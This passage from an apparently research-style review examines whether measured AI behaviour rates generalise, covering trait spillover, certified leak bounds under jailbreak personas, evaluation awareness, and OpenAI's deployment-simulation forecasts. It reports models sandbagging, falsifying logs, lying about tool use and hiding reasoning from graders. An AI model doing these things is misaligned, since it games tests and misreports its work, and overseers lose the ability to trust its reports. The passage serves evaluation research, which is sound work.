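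The factors also describe differences between altered versions of a model, so they have the same limitation that Borsboom found in factors for human intelligence. A company that leaves its assistant unaltered can't infer from these factors that the assistant contains three traits.

### Evidence against a single stable trait

Some of the agreement between models may come from the training text. All three models learned each trait from the same 50 examples, and an example written to show one trait usually shows others too. A text that expresses certainty, for example, may also sound cold. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the examples taught from how the models generalized.

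Much of the spillover also had little to do with the trained trait. The average effect of fine-tuning on other traits, which is the same whichever trait is trained, predicted spillover as well as system prompts for the trained trait did. Whatever the training, Qwen3.5-9B tended to drift back toward its base version, becoming more likely to claim sentience, refusing fewer harmful requests and showing less care for the user. If the tutoring company fine-tuned an assistant to explain fractions more clearly, it might undo some of the supplier's work on sycophancy, even if the training data never mentioned sycophancy.

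The side effects also depended on the training method. If fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both strengthened the same inner trait, they should have similar side effects, but their spillover profiles correlated at only 0.42. Reinforcement learning profiles correlated more strongly across models, at 0.63. A realist may be right that the two methods strengthen different things that produce the same test score, but then the score doesn't identify the trait.

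Many effects ran in only one direction. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. These unequal effects are hard to reconcile with the idea that narcissism and humility are opposite ends of one scale, but they don't rule out a common cause, since one behavior may respond to it more than another. The result again depended on the training method, as the effect in one direction predicted the reverse effect much better for reinforcement learning (a correlation of 0.56) than for fine-tuning (0.18).

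Fine-tuning models for cooperation had some side effects that were the opposite of what the word "cooperative" suggests. It made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests (by 0.84), more punitive (by 0.62), and less agreeable.

Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so they can't say how much an individual spillover would change if they repeated the training. Such random variation would normally weaken the correlation between models, so it doesn't explain the 0.71. A biased grader could explain part of it. If the grader scored a confident tone as narcissism, every model trained to sound certain would appear to become narcissistic. The researchers removed test questions that seemed to measure unintended traits, which should reduce this problem. A second grading model's scores on 1,200 responses had a correlation of 0.92 with the first's.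 However, the researchers compared the grades with human judgment only in spot checks, and Contreras's result for responsiveness is a reason to want more human checks.

### Factors behind benchmark scores

Studies of capabilities have far more data than studies of traits, and they use the same statistical methods. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 groups of questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The groups range from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm.

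In an ordinary latent factor model of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the explained variance. It loaded on most of the question groups and rose with the language model's parameter count. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected size, though a realist might call it general ability, and proposed a model in which size affects several hidden abilities, which in turn affect the scores along an S-shaped curve.

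In this version, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 36 percent, so Kearns's rescaling of the scores had turned one dominant ability into two. The change may have had little to do with size, because the S-shaped curve alone produced nearly the same split. Counting factors is therefore an unreliable way to count a model's real abilities.

Kearns also tested whether the factors predict scores outside the set used to estimate them. The test leaves out one group of questions and estimates each model's abilities from the other 18. It then uses the lowest 80 percent of scores on the omitted group to learn how those scores depend on the abilities, and predicts the highest 20 percent. Kearns repeated this for all 19 groups and compared three methods:

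| Method | Average squared error on the predicted scores |
|---|---|
| Latent factors that depend on size | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Principal components are weighted sums of the observed scores that condense the data without assuming a hidden cause. Both methods that used other scores had much lower average errors than size alone. The latent factors did better than the principal components on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference in average error was not significant (*p* = 0.637). One group of questions, Temporal sequences, accounts for about 70 percent of that difference.

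This is a modest test of prediction elsewhere, because the omitted questions came from the same benchmark and the method needed most models' scores on them before it could predict the rest. To forecast a new assistant's flattery on essays in the same way, the tutoring company would need results on essays from many other assistants. Its forecasts could then be useful, but they would extend a pattern from situations that somebody had already tested.

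### Two readings of a successful prediction

Even if the latent factors had clearly predicted the omitted scores best, the result couldn't have favored realism or instrumentalism, because both would make the same forecast. A realist would say that the factors predict those scores because the same ability produces success on both sets of questions. An instrumentalist would say that the two sets of scores have been correlated in the models so far, perhaps because those models share training data or because the questions are alike.

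Even if a factor model had predicted better than principal components, that wouldn't settle whether the hidden abilities exist. A factor model has an error term for each group of questions, which keeps quirks such as confusing wording out of the ability estimates. This can improve forecasts whether or not the abilities exist. Kearns actually found no clear gain from assuming hidden abilities over summarizing the scores, which is slightly better for the instrumentalist.

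The two readings differ more when researchers intervene. A researcher who has found a common cause should be able to change it and predict which behaviors will follow. The spillover experiments come closest to this, but training changes many parts of a network at once, and the side effects depended on the method. A realist can still argue that narrower traits are real, such as honesty about confidence, where the link between stated and actual honesty held in separate conversations.

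Better evidence would come from inside the network. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 24 traits and measured how each kind of training changed its internal activity on neutral prompts. All the changes pointed in broadly the same direction and had a large component in common. With that component removed, traits that were opposites in behavior were no more opposed in internal activity than random pairs of traits. Of the six factors the researchers had found in behavior in that version of the experiment, only one, related to empathy, reappeared in the internal activity more clearly than chance would explain. The model is small, and averages over neutral prompts could miss a trait that becomes active only when a student is wrong.

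## Experiments on whether measured rates hold under changed conditions

A tester can leave a model's internals alone, change one condition, and measure the behavior rate again. Published certificates put a statistical bound on a model's behavior over prompts that a program generates. They are a good place to start because their conditions are stated precisely.

### Driving questions in sun and rain

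Chaudhary and colleagues used their programming language, Lumos, to test two small models that read images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. A Lumos program picked the elements of a street scene, such as whether a barrier blocked the road, and a driving simulator turned them into a picture. The model answered a yes-or-no question about the picture, and its reply was scored by matching its text against the correct answer. The table gives the 95 percent Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for each model's rate of correct answers.

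| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | LLaVA | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

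Qwen2-VL's observed accuracy on right turns fell from 83.2 percent in clear weather to 6.0 percent in rain. The clear-weather interval could still be correct, because it applies only to scenes that the clear-weather program can generate and doesn't bound the model's accuracy in rain.

Although rain made the models worse at some things, both were right far more often about stopping. Both results are consistent with rain simply making the models more cautious, since they would then say "stop" more often and "turn" less often. The stopping figures also depend on how often the program places a barrier in the road. A model that always answered "stop" would be right exactly as often as a barrier appeared, so adding barriers would raise its certified accuracy.

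Chaudhary and colleagues describe Qwen2-VL's answers about right turns in rain as incorrect and unsafe at least 90 percent of the time. The answers were incorrect under their grading rule, but "unsafe" is harder to defend because the road was always clear for the turn and they were testing for an unnecessary "no". In one example, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor, which a careful driver might also say.

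They also report using 200 scenes per test, but 200 yes-or-no verdicts can't produce a rate of 83.2 percent. That rate would fit 208 correct answers out of 250. The discrepancy hardly matters for such a large drop, but it could matter for a claim that a rate is just below some limit.

### From one reply to every reply

In the driving tests, each picture produced one answer. A prompt can also have many possible replies, some of them harmful but rare. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, describe a program that bounds the total probability of the bad ones. BEAVER needs access to the probabilities that the model gives to each next token (a word or part of a word), and it works as follows:

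1. Take the most probable reply, finished or unfinished, that the program hasn't yet dealt with.
2. If it is unfinished, have the model compute the probability of every possible next token, and add the longer replies to the list.
3. If it is finished, grade it and add its probability to the total for good replies or the total for bad ones.
4. Stop when every unfinished reply has a probability below a chosen threshold, or when the computing budget runs out.

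Suppose the good replies found so far have a total probability of 50 percent and the bad ones 20 percent. The remaining 30 percent could be good or bad, so the probability of a bad reply is between 20 and 50 percent. These limits have no sampling error.

BEAVER grades complete replies, so it could handle an assistant that opens with praise and then corrects the student. But the number of possible replies grows quickly with length, and Wadhwa and colleagues limited replies to 16 or 32 tokens, far fewer than a tutoring assistant usually writes.

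Chaudhary and colleagues combined BEAVER with Lumos to study leaks of private email addresses. They took ten requests based on emails from the energy company Enron. Each request was a list of names and addresses that ended with a name whose address was missing. For each request, a Lumos program generated 50 prompts by putting a random mixture of jailbreak instructions and other text before it. BEAVER then bounded the probability that the model would reveal no private address in response to each prompt. The researchers combined the bounds for the 50 prompts into a 95 percent interval for the average probability. They used an empirical Bernstein bound because the Clopper–Pearson method handles only yes-or-no verdicts.

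The intervals for revealing nothing, averaged over the ten requests, ran from 39 to 90 percent for Llama-3.2 (3B) and from 52 to 76 percent for Qwen-3 (4B). The paper's claim that Qwen-3 has at least a 24 percent chance of leaking an address comes from the 76 percent upper limit. Each of the ten intervals has 95 percent confidence, but their average may not, because the chance that at least one of ten such intervals misses the true rate could be as high as 50 percent.

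When the researchers instead drew one reply per prompt, the interval for the share of replies that revealed nothing was 94 to 99 percent for both models. They attribute the difference to decoding, the rule for choosing words from the model's probabilities. The sampled replies used each model's default rule, while BEAVER covered every reply the model could generate. If they are right, the choice of decoding rule changes Qwen-3's leak rate from at most 6 percent to at least 24 percent. A company that ran the model under a different rule could not rely on either figure.

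### The share of risky prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER differently in their own privacy test. They called a prompt risky if the model had more than a 10 percent chance of producing any of 3,294 listed Enron addresses. An address counted as a leak even if it belonged to someone other than the person named in the request.

The evaluation distribution had 50 base requests, each paired with 100 to 200 adversarial system prompts made from a fixed bank of jailbreak personas and instructions. The researchers drew 300 of these pairs uniformly at random and ran them on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the pairs in the distribution were risky for each model. The five models' confidence intervals overlapped, so the test didn't show that any model leaked less than the others.

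This figure isn't directly comparable with the 24 percent from Lumos, which is an average probability for different requests, attacks and models. If at least 42 percent of pairs have a leak probability above 10 percent, the average leak probability is more than 4.2 percent and could be much higher.

The models differed more on the other two tasks. The certified minimum for insecure code was at least 27 percent for every model and 46 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. For toxic text, it was 14 percent for Qwen3-4B and between 83 and 90 percent for three of the other models. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxicity but not for insecure code, so a buyer couldn't infer one result from the other.

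The certificates are better at showing risk than at ruling it out, because BEAVER leaves some prompts unresolved. For insecure code, it classified 103 of Qwen3-4B's 300 prompts as risky and 54 as safe, and left 143 unresolved. This puts the true share of risky prompts between about 29 and 86 percent, counting the unresolved prompts as safe for the lower limit and risky for the upper limit. A larger sample would hardly narrow this range. To narrow it, BEAVER would have to examine more replies to the unresolved prompts.

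Nazeri and colleagues bound the probability of harm for one prompt at a time. In one experiment, they asked Llama-3.2 (3B) for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three listed chemicals. At one setting, they proved by search that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million, while sampling gave an upper limit of 5.2 percent. The true probability could be anywhere in that range, which spans five orders of magnitude.

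At a lower temperature, the proven minimum fell below one in a quintillion. The true probability may not have fallen as far, because the search may have missed harmful replies. Still, proving a minimum at one setting doesn't prove it at another.

The same word "certified" can therefore apply to quite different quantities.

| Work | What the testers drew at random | What they bounded |
|---|---|---|
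| Chaudhary and colleagues, driving | Street scenes for one question in one kind of weather | The rate of correct answers |
| Chaudhary and colleagues, privacy | Attack text placed before one request | The average probability that the model reveals no address |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Pairs of a request and an adversarial system prompt | The share of pairs with a leak probability above 10 percent |
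| Nazeri and colleagues | Replies to one prompt, for the upper limit only | The probability of a harmful reply to that prompt |

### Attacks from a fixed bank

Wadhwa and colleagues say that a tester needs a distribution covering the attacks, jailbreaks and contexts in which someone might make a request. A bank of personas can't provide one, because it contains attacks that somebody had already thought of, with probabilities the researchers chose, and none of the attacks changes in response to what the model does.

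If a supplier trained its model to resist every persona in the bank, the certified share of risky prompts could fall to zero, while an attacker who wrote a new persona could still succeed on the first try. The certificate would be correct, but the phrase "adversarial distribution" could easily mislead a buyer into thinking the certificate covered such attacks.

A high certified rate is more informative. If the average leak probability is above 4.2 percent, someone who draws 50 pairs at random and collects one reply to each has at least an 88 percent chance of seeing a leak. An attacker who could tell which pairs were worst would need fewer pairs for the same chance. These calculations also assume that the model uses the decoding rule BEAVER tested.

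Lumos programs can describe conversations as well as single prompts. In one example, questions of similar meaning are linked in a network, and the program follows a random path from one question to the next. This tests whether a model that refuses at first will comply later. The certificate applies to paths through that network, so it doesn't cover conversations in which a person changes the subject or asks a question that isn't in the network.

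Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that anyone adopting a model recompute its certificate for the prompts they expect it to receive. This is good advice for ordinary users' prompts but not for an attacker's.

### When a test gets old

Ordinary users change too, even when nobody is trying to break the model. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early handwriting-recognition contest in which census workers wrote the training examples and high-school students wrote the test examples. Programs with error rates below 1 percent on the workers' writing did substantially worse on the students'.

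Their own study looks at the date of the material. They ran 19 open models on 12 sets of questions with known dates, on subjects such as patents, news, medical research and court decisions. The 19 were 13 models plus second versions of six of them, set to reason at length before answering. Each model stayed the same throughout, so differences between its scores for different years came from the questions rather than from updates to the model.

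The researchers used a model's scores on older questions to predict its scores on newer ones. For example, they could predict its score on questions from 2020 using its score on questions from 2019, 2018 or an earlier year. Prediction errors tended to grow gradually as the gap between the years widened, and the largest errors grew most.

Evaluators commonly pool questions from many years into one score. Using only the latest year's score cut the average error by about a third. With monthly data, using only the latest month cut it by about a fifth, and forecasting methods that modeled the trend did even better. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, using the latest month's score cut the error by 45 percent compared with using the average of past months.

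Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on more recent questions about which paper a scientific passage cites, but better on questions about more recent news. A company therefore can't correct an old score by subtracting a standard amount for its age.

Old scores caused less trouble for choosing between models, at least over short periods. Using the latest month's score made forecasts more accurate but did not make it easier to pick the best model, because the models shared much of the error. Rankings changed more over years. Forecasting methods that accounted for dates roughly halved how often the selected model scored more than two points below the best one.

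The study measures how well models do tasks. A summarization test comes closest to measuring a behavior rate, but it scores only whether a model writes exactly three bullet points with at most 50 words in total. None of the 12 sets measures tendencies in how models treat users, such as flattery, honesty or refusal. The rates of these behaviors might change more slowly than accuracy on recent news, or change suddenly when students learn a new way to argue with the assistant.

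The researchers also used only past material, some of which the models may have seen in training. This can raise scores on older questions and make a change in memorization look like a change in difficulty. On LiveCodeBench, the advantage of recent scores remained after the researchers accounted for training dates, which partly eases this concern for programming questions.

The study gives the tutoring company a good reason to record when students wrote the messages in its pool. Suppose the company drew 250 messages from each of the last four terms and found no flattery. The upper limit on the flattery rate is 0.30 percent for the whole pool, but 1.2 percent for the latest term alone. The latest term's limit may be the better forecast if students' habits are changing, and the company could tighten it by drawing all 1,000 messages from that term.

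### Looking for recognition inside the model

A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognizes the test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) examined whether Llama-3.3-70B internally represents the difference between testing and deployment. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. They built each probe by subtracting the model's average activity in examples associated with deployment from its average activity in examples associated with testing.

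The researchers built 480 probes, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers of the network, and kept the best layer for each set. The probe they chose for further work gave a random test prompt a more test-like score than a random deployment prompt about 82 percent of the time. Chance would give 50 percent, and a classifier that used only the prompt's length scored 58 percent. The 82 percent figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the probe's layer using the same data, but the probe also did well on other collections of test and deployment prompts.

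In four sets of prompts that researchers use to test for deception, the probe classified 37, 81, 94 and 100 percent of the prompts as tests. The set with the lowest figure had short descriptions of fairly realistic situations. The other three may not give a representative sample of how a model behaves when it could deceive someone.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Nguyen and colleagues tried to change the model's behavior by adding the probe's direction to its internal activity, a method called *steering*. They first told the model to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Steering with the probe recovered less than 5 percent of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in deployment recovered 83 percent.

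The wording of the prompt evidently mattered much more than this particular internal direction. The experiment doesn't show how a model would behave without an instruction to sandbag. Steering can also work for reasons unrelated to recognizing a test. One internal feature associated with Japanese emoticons recovered about 22 percent of the lost accuracy, and the best result for any feature was 25 percent.

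Researchers can also check a model's responses for signs that the model recognized a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, six models each gave three responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty, and a grading model looked for such signs. The grader found none in at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses. It had instructions to choose the lower category when in doubt, so it may have missed some weak signs.

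The probe's score for a prompt correlated only weakly with the grader's score for the response. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction. Yet steering toward the probe's "evaluation" side could make models mention tests more. These results are another reason not to assume that a model is unaware of being tested because it doesn't mention it, though the weak correlation could also mean that the probe picks up the style of the prompt.

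### Whether recognition changes the rate

The simplest way to find out whether recognizing a test affects a behavior rate is to compare responses that mention a test with responses that don't. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test refused more often and got higher safety scores.

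This comparison can mislead because the prompts differ. A crude request for a dangerous recipe may both look like a test and lead to a refusal, while a subtle request may do neither. Mentions of testing would then correlate with refusals even if recognizing the test had no effect on whether the model refuses.

A better experiment keeps the prompt the same and edits the model's written reasoning. After the model reasons about a task, researchers delete its remarks about testing or insert new ones, have it continue from the edited text, and compare the rates of bad behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Schoen and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that it changed the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule.

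In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes that work as showing that awareness of testing causally affected misbehavior by its model o3. The post then examines where the awareness came from. The share of o3's responses to alignment tests that mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during a part of training that rewarded success on difficult tasks. This part came before any safety training and included no alignment tests. On tests of what the model could do, the share stayed at zero.

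OpenAI uses the broader term *metagaming* for reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's story, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. More metagaming didn't consistently come with better behavior. In one test, the model had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had already submitted in private, and could falsify the copy to seem less interested in power. It reasoned about oversight more as training went on, but its rate of misbehavior ended close to where it had started.

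OpenAI also compared o3 at the end of this training with the version it later released. In a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of responses and misbehavior from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In a test where high scores would lead to restrictions on the model, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and deliberate underperformance from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

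The improvement on log falsification looks excellent, but OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. The 0.7 percent rate correctly describes the test either way, but the two explanations have very different consequences for a forecast about deployment.

The size of the effect differs across experiments on other models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted and removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and that these edits had at most small effects on the models' answers. It also reports that Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed safety-related behavior by steering models' internal activity, but that the size and even the direction of the change varied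 between models.

These results may be compatible. The experiments used different models and tasks, and deleting a model's remark about a test doesn't remove whatever led the model to write it, so the model may still represent the prompt as a test and behave the same way. Inserting a remark may change behavior even if the model hasn't recognized a test, because the model may respond to the remark as it would to an instruction. Steering avoids both problems but may change more than recognition, as the emoticon feature suggests.

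*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that a model trying to satisfy researchers may misbehave in a test because the test seems to call for misbehavior. Awareness of being tested could then make a model look less safe than it is, whereas people usually worry that it makes a model look safer. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic made them more likely to detect signs of a test. Steering GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy-related features raised its awareness about as much as steering with scheming-related ones did. These results support a link between sycophancy and awareness, but they don't show that awareness causes misbehavior. Still, because it might, a tester can't assume that a misbehavior rate measured on an aware model is too low.

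The hardest case to study is a model that recognizes a test and doesn't mention it, because researchers have no record of when this happens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to leave a marker in its response when it takes a prompt for a test, but not to mention tests in its reasoning. The markers give researchers a record they can use to check whether a proposed detector finds silent recognition. A detector that works on this model might still fail on one that learned to stay silent about tests in ordinary training.

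*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested.

The tutoring company might discard the affected responses. Suppose that its 1,000 replies contain no flattery and the assistant's reasoning mentions a test in 206 of them. The remaining 794 give an upper limit of 0.38 percent, only slightly above the original 0.30. But this limit applies only to messages that don't make the assistant mention a test. If blatant requests for praise prompt those mentions, the company has discarded the messages most likely to produce flattery when students send them next term. The company would learn more by rewriting those 206 messages to look like ordinary students' questions and running them again.

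## Forecast rates compared with deployed systems, and incident reports

Checking a forecast of a new model's behavior requires measuring that behavior after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast behavior rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 using users' conversations with the preceding model, then compared the forecasts with the rates in real use.

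### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest. What remains is the *prefix*.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each behavior and count how often it occurs. That share is the forecast.
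5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations.

Before switching to a new assistant, the tutoring company could do the same with last term's conversations. Most prefixes contain replies by the old model, so the new model has to continue a conversation that another model began. It writes only one reply, because the researchers found no meaningful improvement in early trials with several turns.

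The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven concerned content such as harassment, sexual material or encouragement of emotional dependence, and most of the other nine concerned deception about the model's own work, such as inventing a tool's output. GPT-5 Thinking graded every simulated and real reply.

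### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates across 60 pairs of a behavior and a release. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some of these behaviors are a hundred times as common as others. A method can score well by distinguishing common behaviors from rare ones, and the old model's rates would also do that.

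Predicting whether a behavior will become more or less common is harder. OpenAI already had a test set for this, called Challenging Prompts, made of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Simulation and Challenging Prompts both produced forecasts for nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92 percent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 percent).

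The gap is partly an artifact, because three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremist content, where the test gave every model a failure rate of zero and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Misses in those cases matter less because many of the changes could be noise, but a developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot.

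The researchers had also preregistered a comparison with a much cheaper forecast, which repeats the previous model's rate. They scored each forecast *p* by

−[ *K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*) ] / *N*,

where *K* is the number of real replies that showed the behavior, out of *N*. The score is lowest when *p* equals the observed rate. Simulation had the better score on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study gives no support to the hypothesis that it beats repetition (*p*-value 0.66). The table shows some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

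| Behavior | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.2's rate, repeated | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |

The score gives the most weight to common behaviors. Simulation's large loss on fabricated facts almost cancels its large gain on lying about tools, and most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking. Repetition is also hard to beat when a behavior's rate changes little. Simulation came closer than repetition on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9.

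*Calculator hacking* means using the web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had been a search. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall sharply from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but the real rate tripled. Chance can't explain the error. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replies, it was based on about three cases. The exact upper limit for three cases is 3.9 per 100,000 with 95 percent confidence, and the observed rate was nine times that. The limit may still have been correct for GPT-5.4's replies inside the simulation, which are what the researchers sampled.

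### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users of the new model hold different conversations, or because the simulation treats the model differently from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let *r*(5.4 → 5.2) be its simulated rate on prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment, *r*(5.4 → 5.4) its simulated rate on prefixes from its own, and *r*(5.4) its real rate. Then

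*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [ *r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ *r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4) ].

The left bracketed ratio is the error from changed conversations, and the right one is the error from the environment. The two errors can partly cancel if one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for any of the 20 behaviors would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and the software ChatGPT runs on, which they have since fixed. Tools also add error, because a web search in a replay may return different results from the original.

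Reweighting the test messages would not have helped, because the error remained even when the inputs were right. A rate claim therefore has to describe the environment as carefully as the messages, including the software that generates the replies. The tutoring company could test its environment in advance by replaying the old assistant's conversations with that same assistant and comparing the resulting rate with the one already observed in use. If the rates differed, any forecast for the new assistant would be in doubt. Matching rates would be reassuring, but the forecast could still be wrong because the new assistant might rely on a tool that the old one seldom used.

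Mukundan and colleagues object that what users write depends on what the model has just written. In the decomposition, this effect was modest for these releases. But each model replaced a similar one in the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after a large jump in what a model can do.

For a typical behavior, the weekly rate varied more during one model's deployment than the rate changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may be due to OpenAI updating the system prompt during deployment. The researchers had drawn prefixes from a long period, and they now think using only the latest conversations might have given better forecasts. Thomas and colleagues found the same for dated benchmark questions.

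### Limits of the study

OpenAI tested its own method on private data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The sample covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excludes OpenAI employees, Enterprise customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and use of Codex or the API. A tutoring company's assistant built on the API, for example, would be excluded.

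Using the same graders for the simulation and real use makes the comparison fair, but it also hides their mistakes. If a grader missed half of all lies about tools in both settings, a forecast could match the measured rate exactly and still be half the true rate. Graders do make systematic mistakes. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced one low score for hateful content to requests for translations of hateful text, which its policies allow. Graders for the deceptive behaviors also read the model's written reasoning. They count a reply as a fabricated fact, for example, if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. A model that stopped writing down such doubts would appear more honest.

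Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also made after its release. The team registered a set on March 6, 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered a new set on April 20, one day before anyone looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors. One had made Challenging Prompts look worse. The other had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made repetition look worse.

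| Version | Better than repetition | Better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

The forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the final result against Challenging Prompts should not be called confirmatory, even though its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Because they report their full record, the study is easier to trust than if they had reported only a single favorable figure.

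### Misbehavior that nobody had listed

A forecast covers only the behaviors on its list. The third preregistered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more. This threshold comes from the binomial formula used for the exact limit. Among 700,000 real replies, a behavior with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur 20 times on average, with a 0.5 percent chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed at most ten unknown kinds, so the chance that any kind at least this common would occur fewer than ten times is at most 5 percent.

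They then searched the replies with an automated audit and found no new kind. This supports the hypothesis only if the audit detects every kind that occurs at least ten times. The evidence for that is a single case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. In a later analysis, the audit found it in simulated replies that OpenAI could have produced before releasing that model. But calculator hacking was common in GPT-5.1 and leaves an obvious trace in the record of tool use. The audit might miss a subtler deception even if it occurred hundreds of times.

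OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and still relies on adversarial tests for those.

### Whether models recognize the replay

Real prefixes should give a model fewer clues that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model classify each conversation as real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, the broader category of reasoning about oversight.

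| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% |

The difference from the scheming tests is large, and it makes simulation a much better way to measure ordinary behavior. The similar figures for simulation and real use are weaker evidence, because the classifier had to tell real use from tests, not from replays. It could flag about 5 percent of both even if they differed in many other ways. A model can also behave differently in a test it doesn't recognize. The forecast for calculator hacking was badly wrong in a simulation that apparently contained few clues that it was a simulation.

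Agents that write code are harder to simulate, because one task may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge was then shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time without these aids and 49.5 percent with them; chance would be 50 percent.

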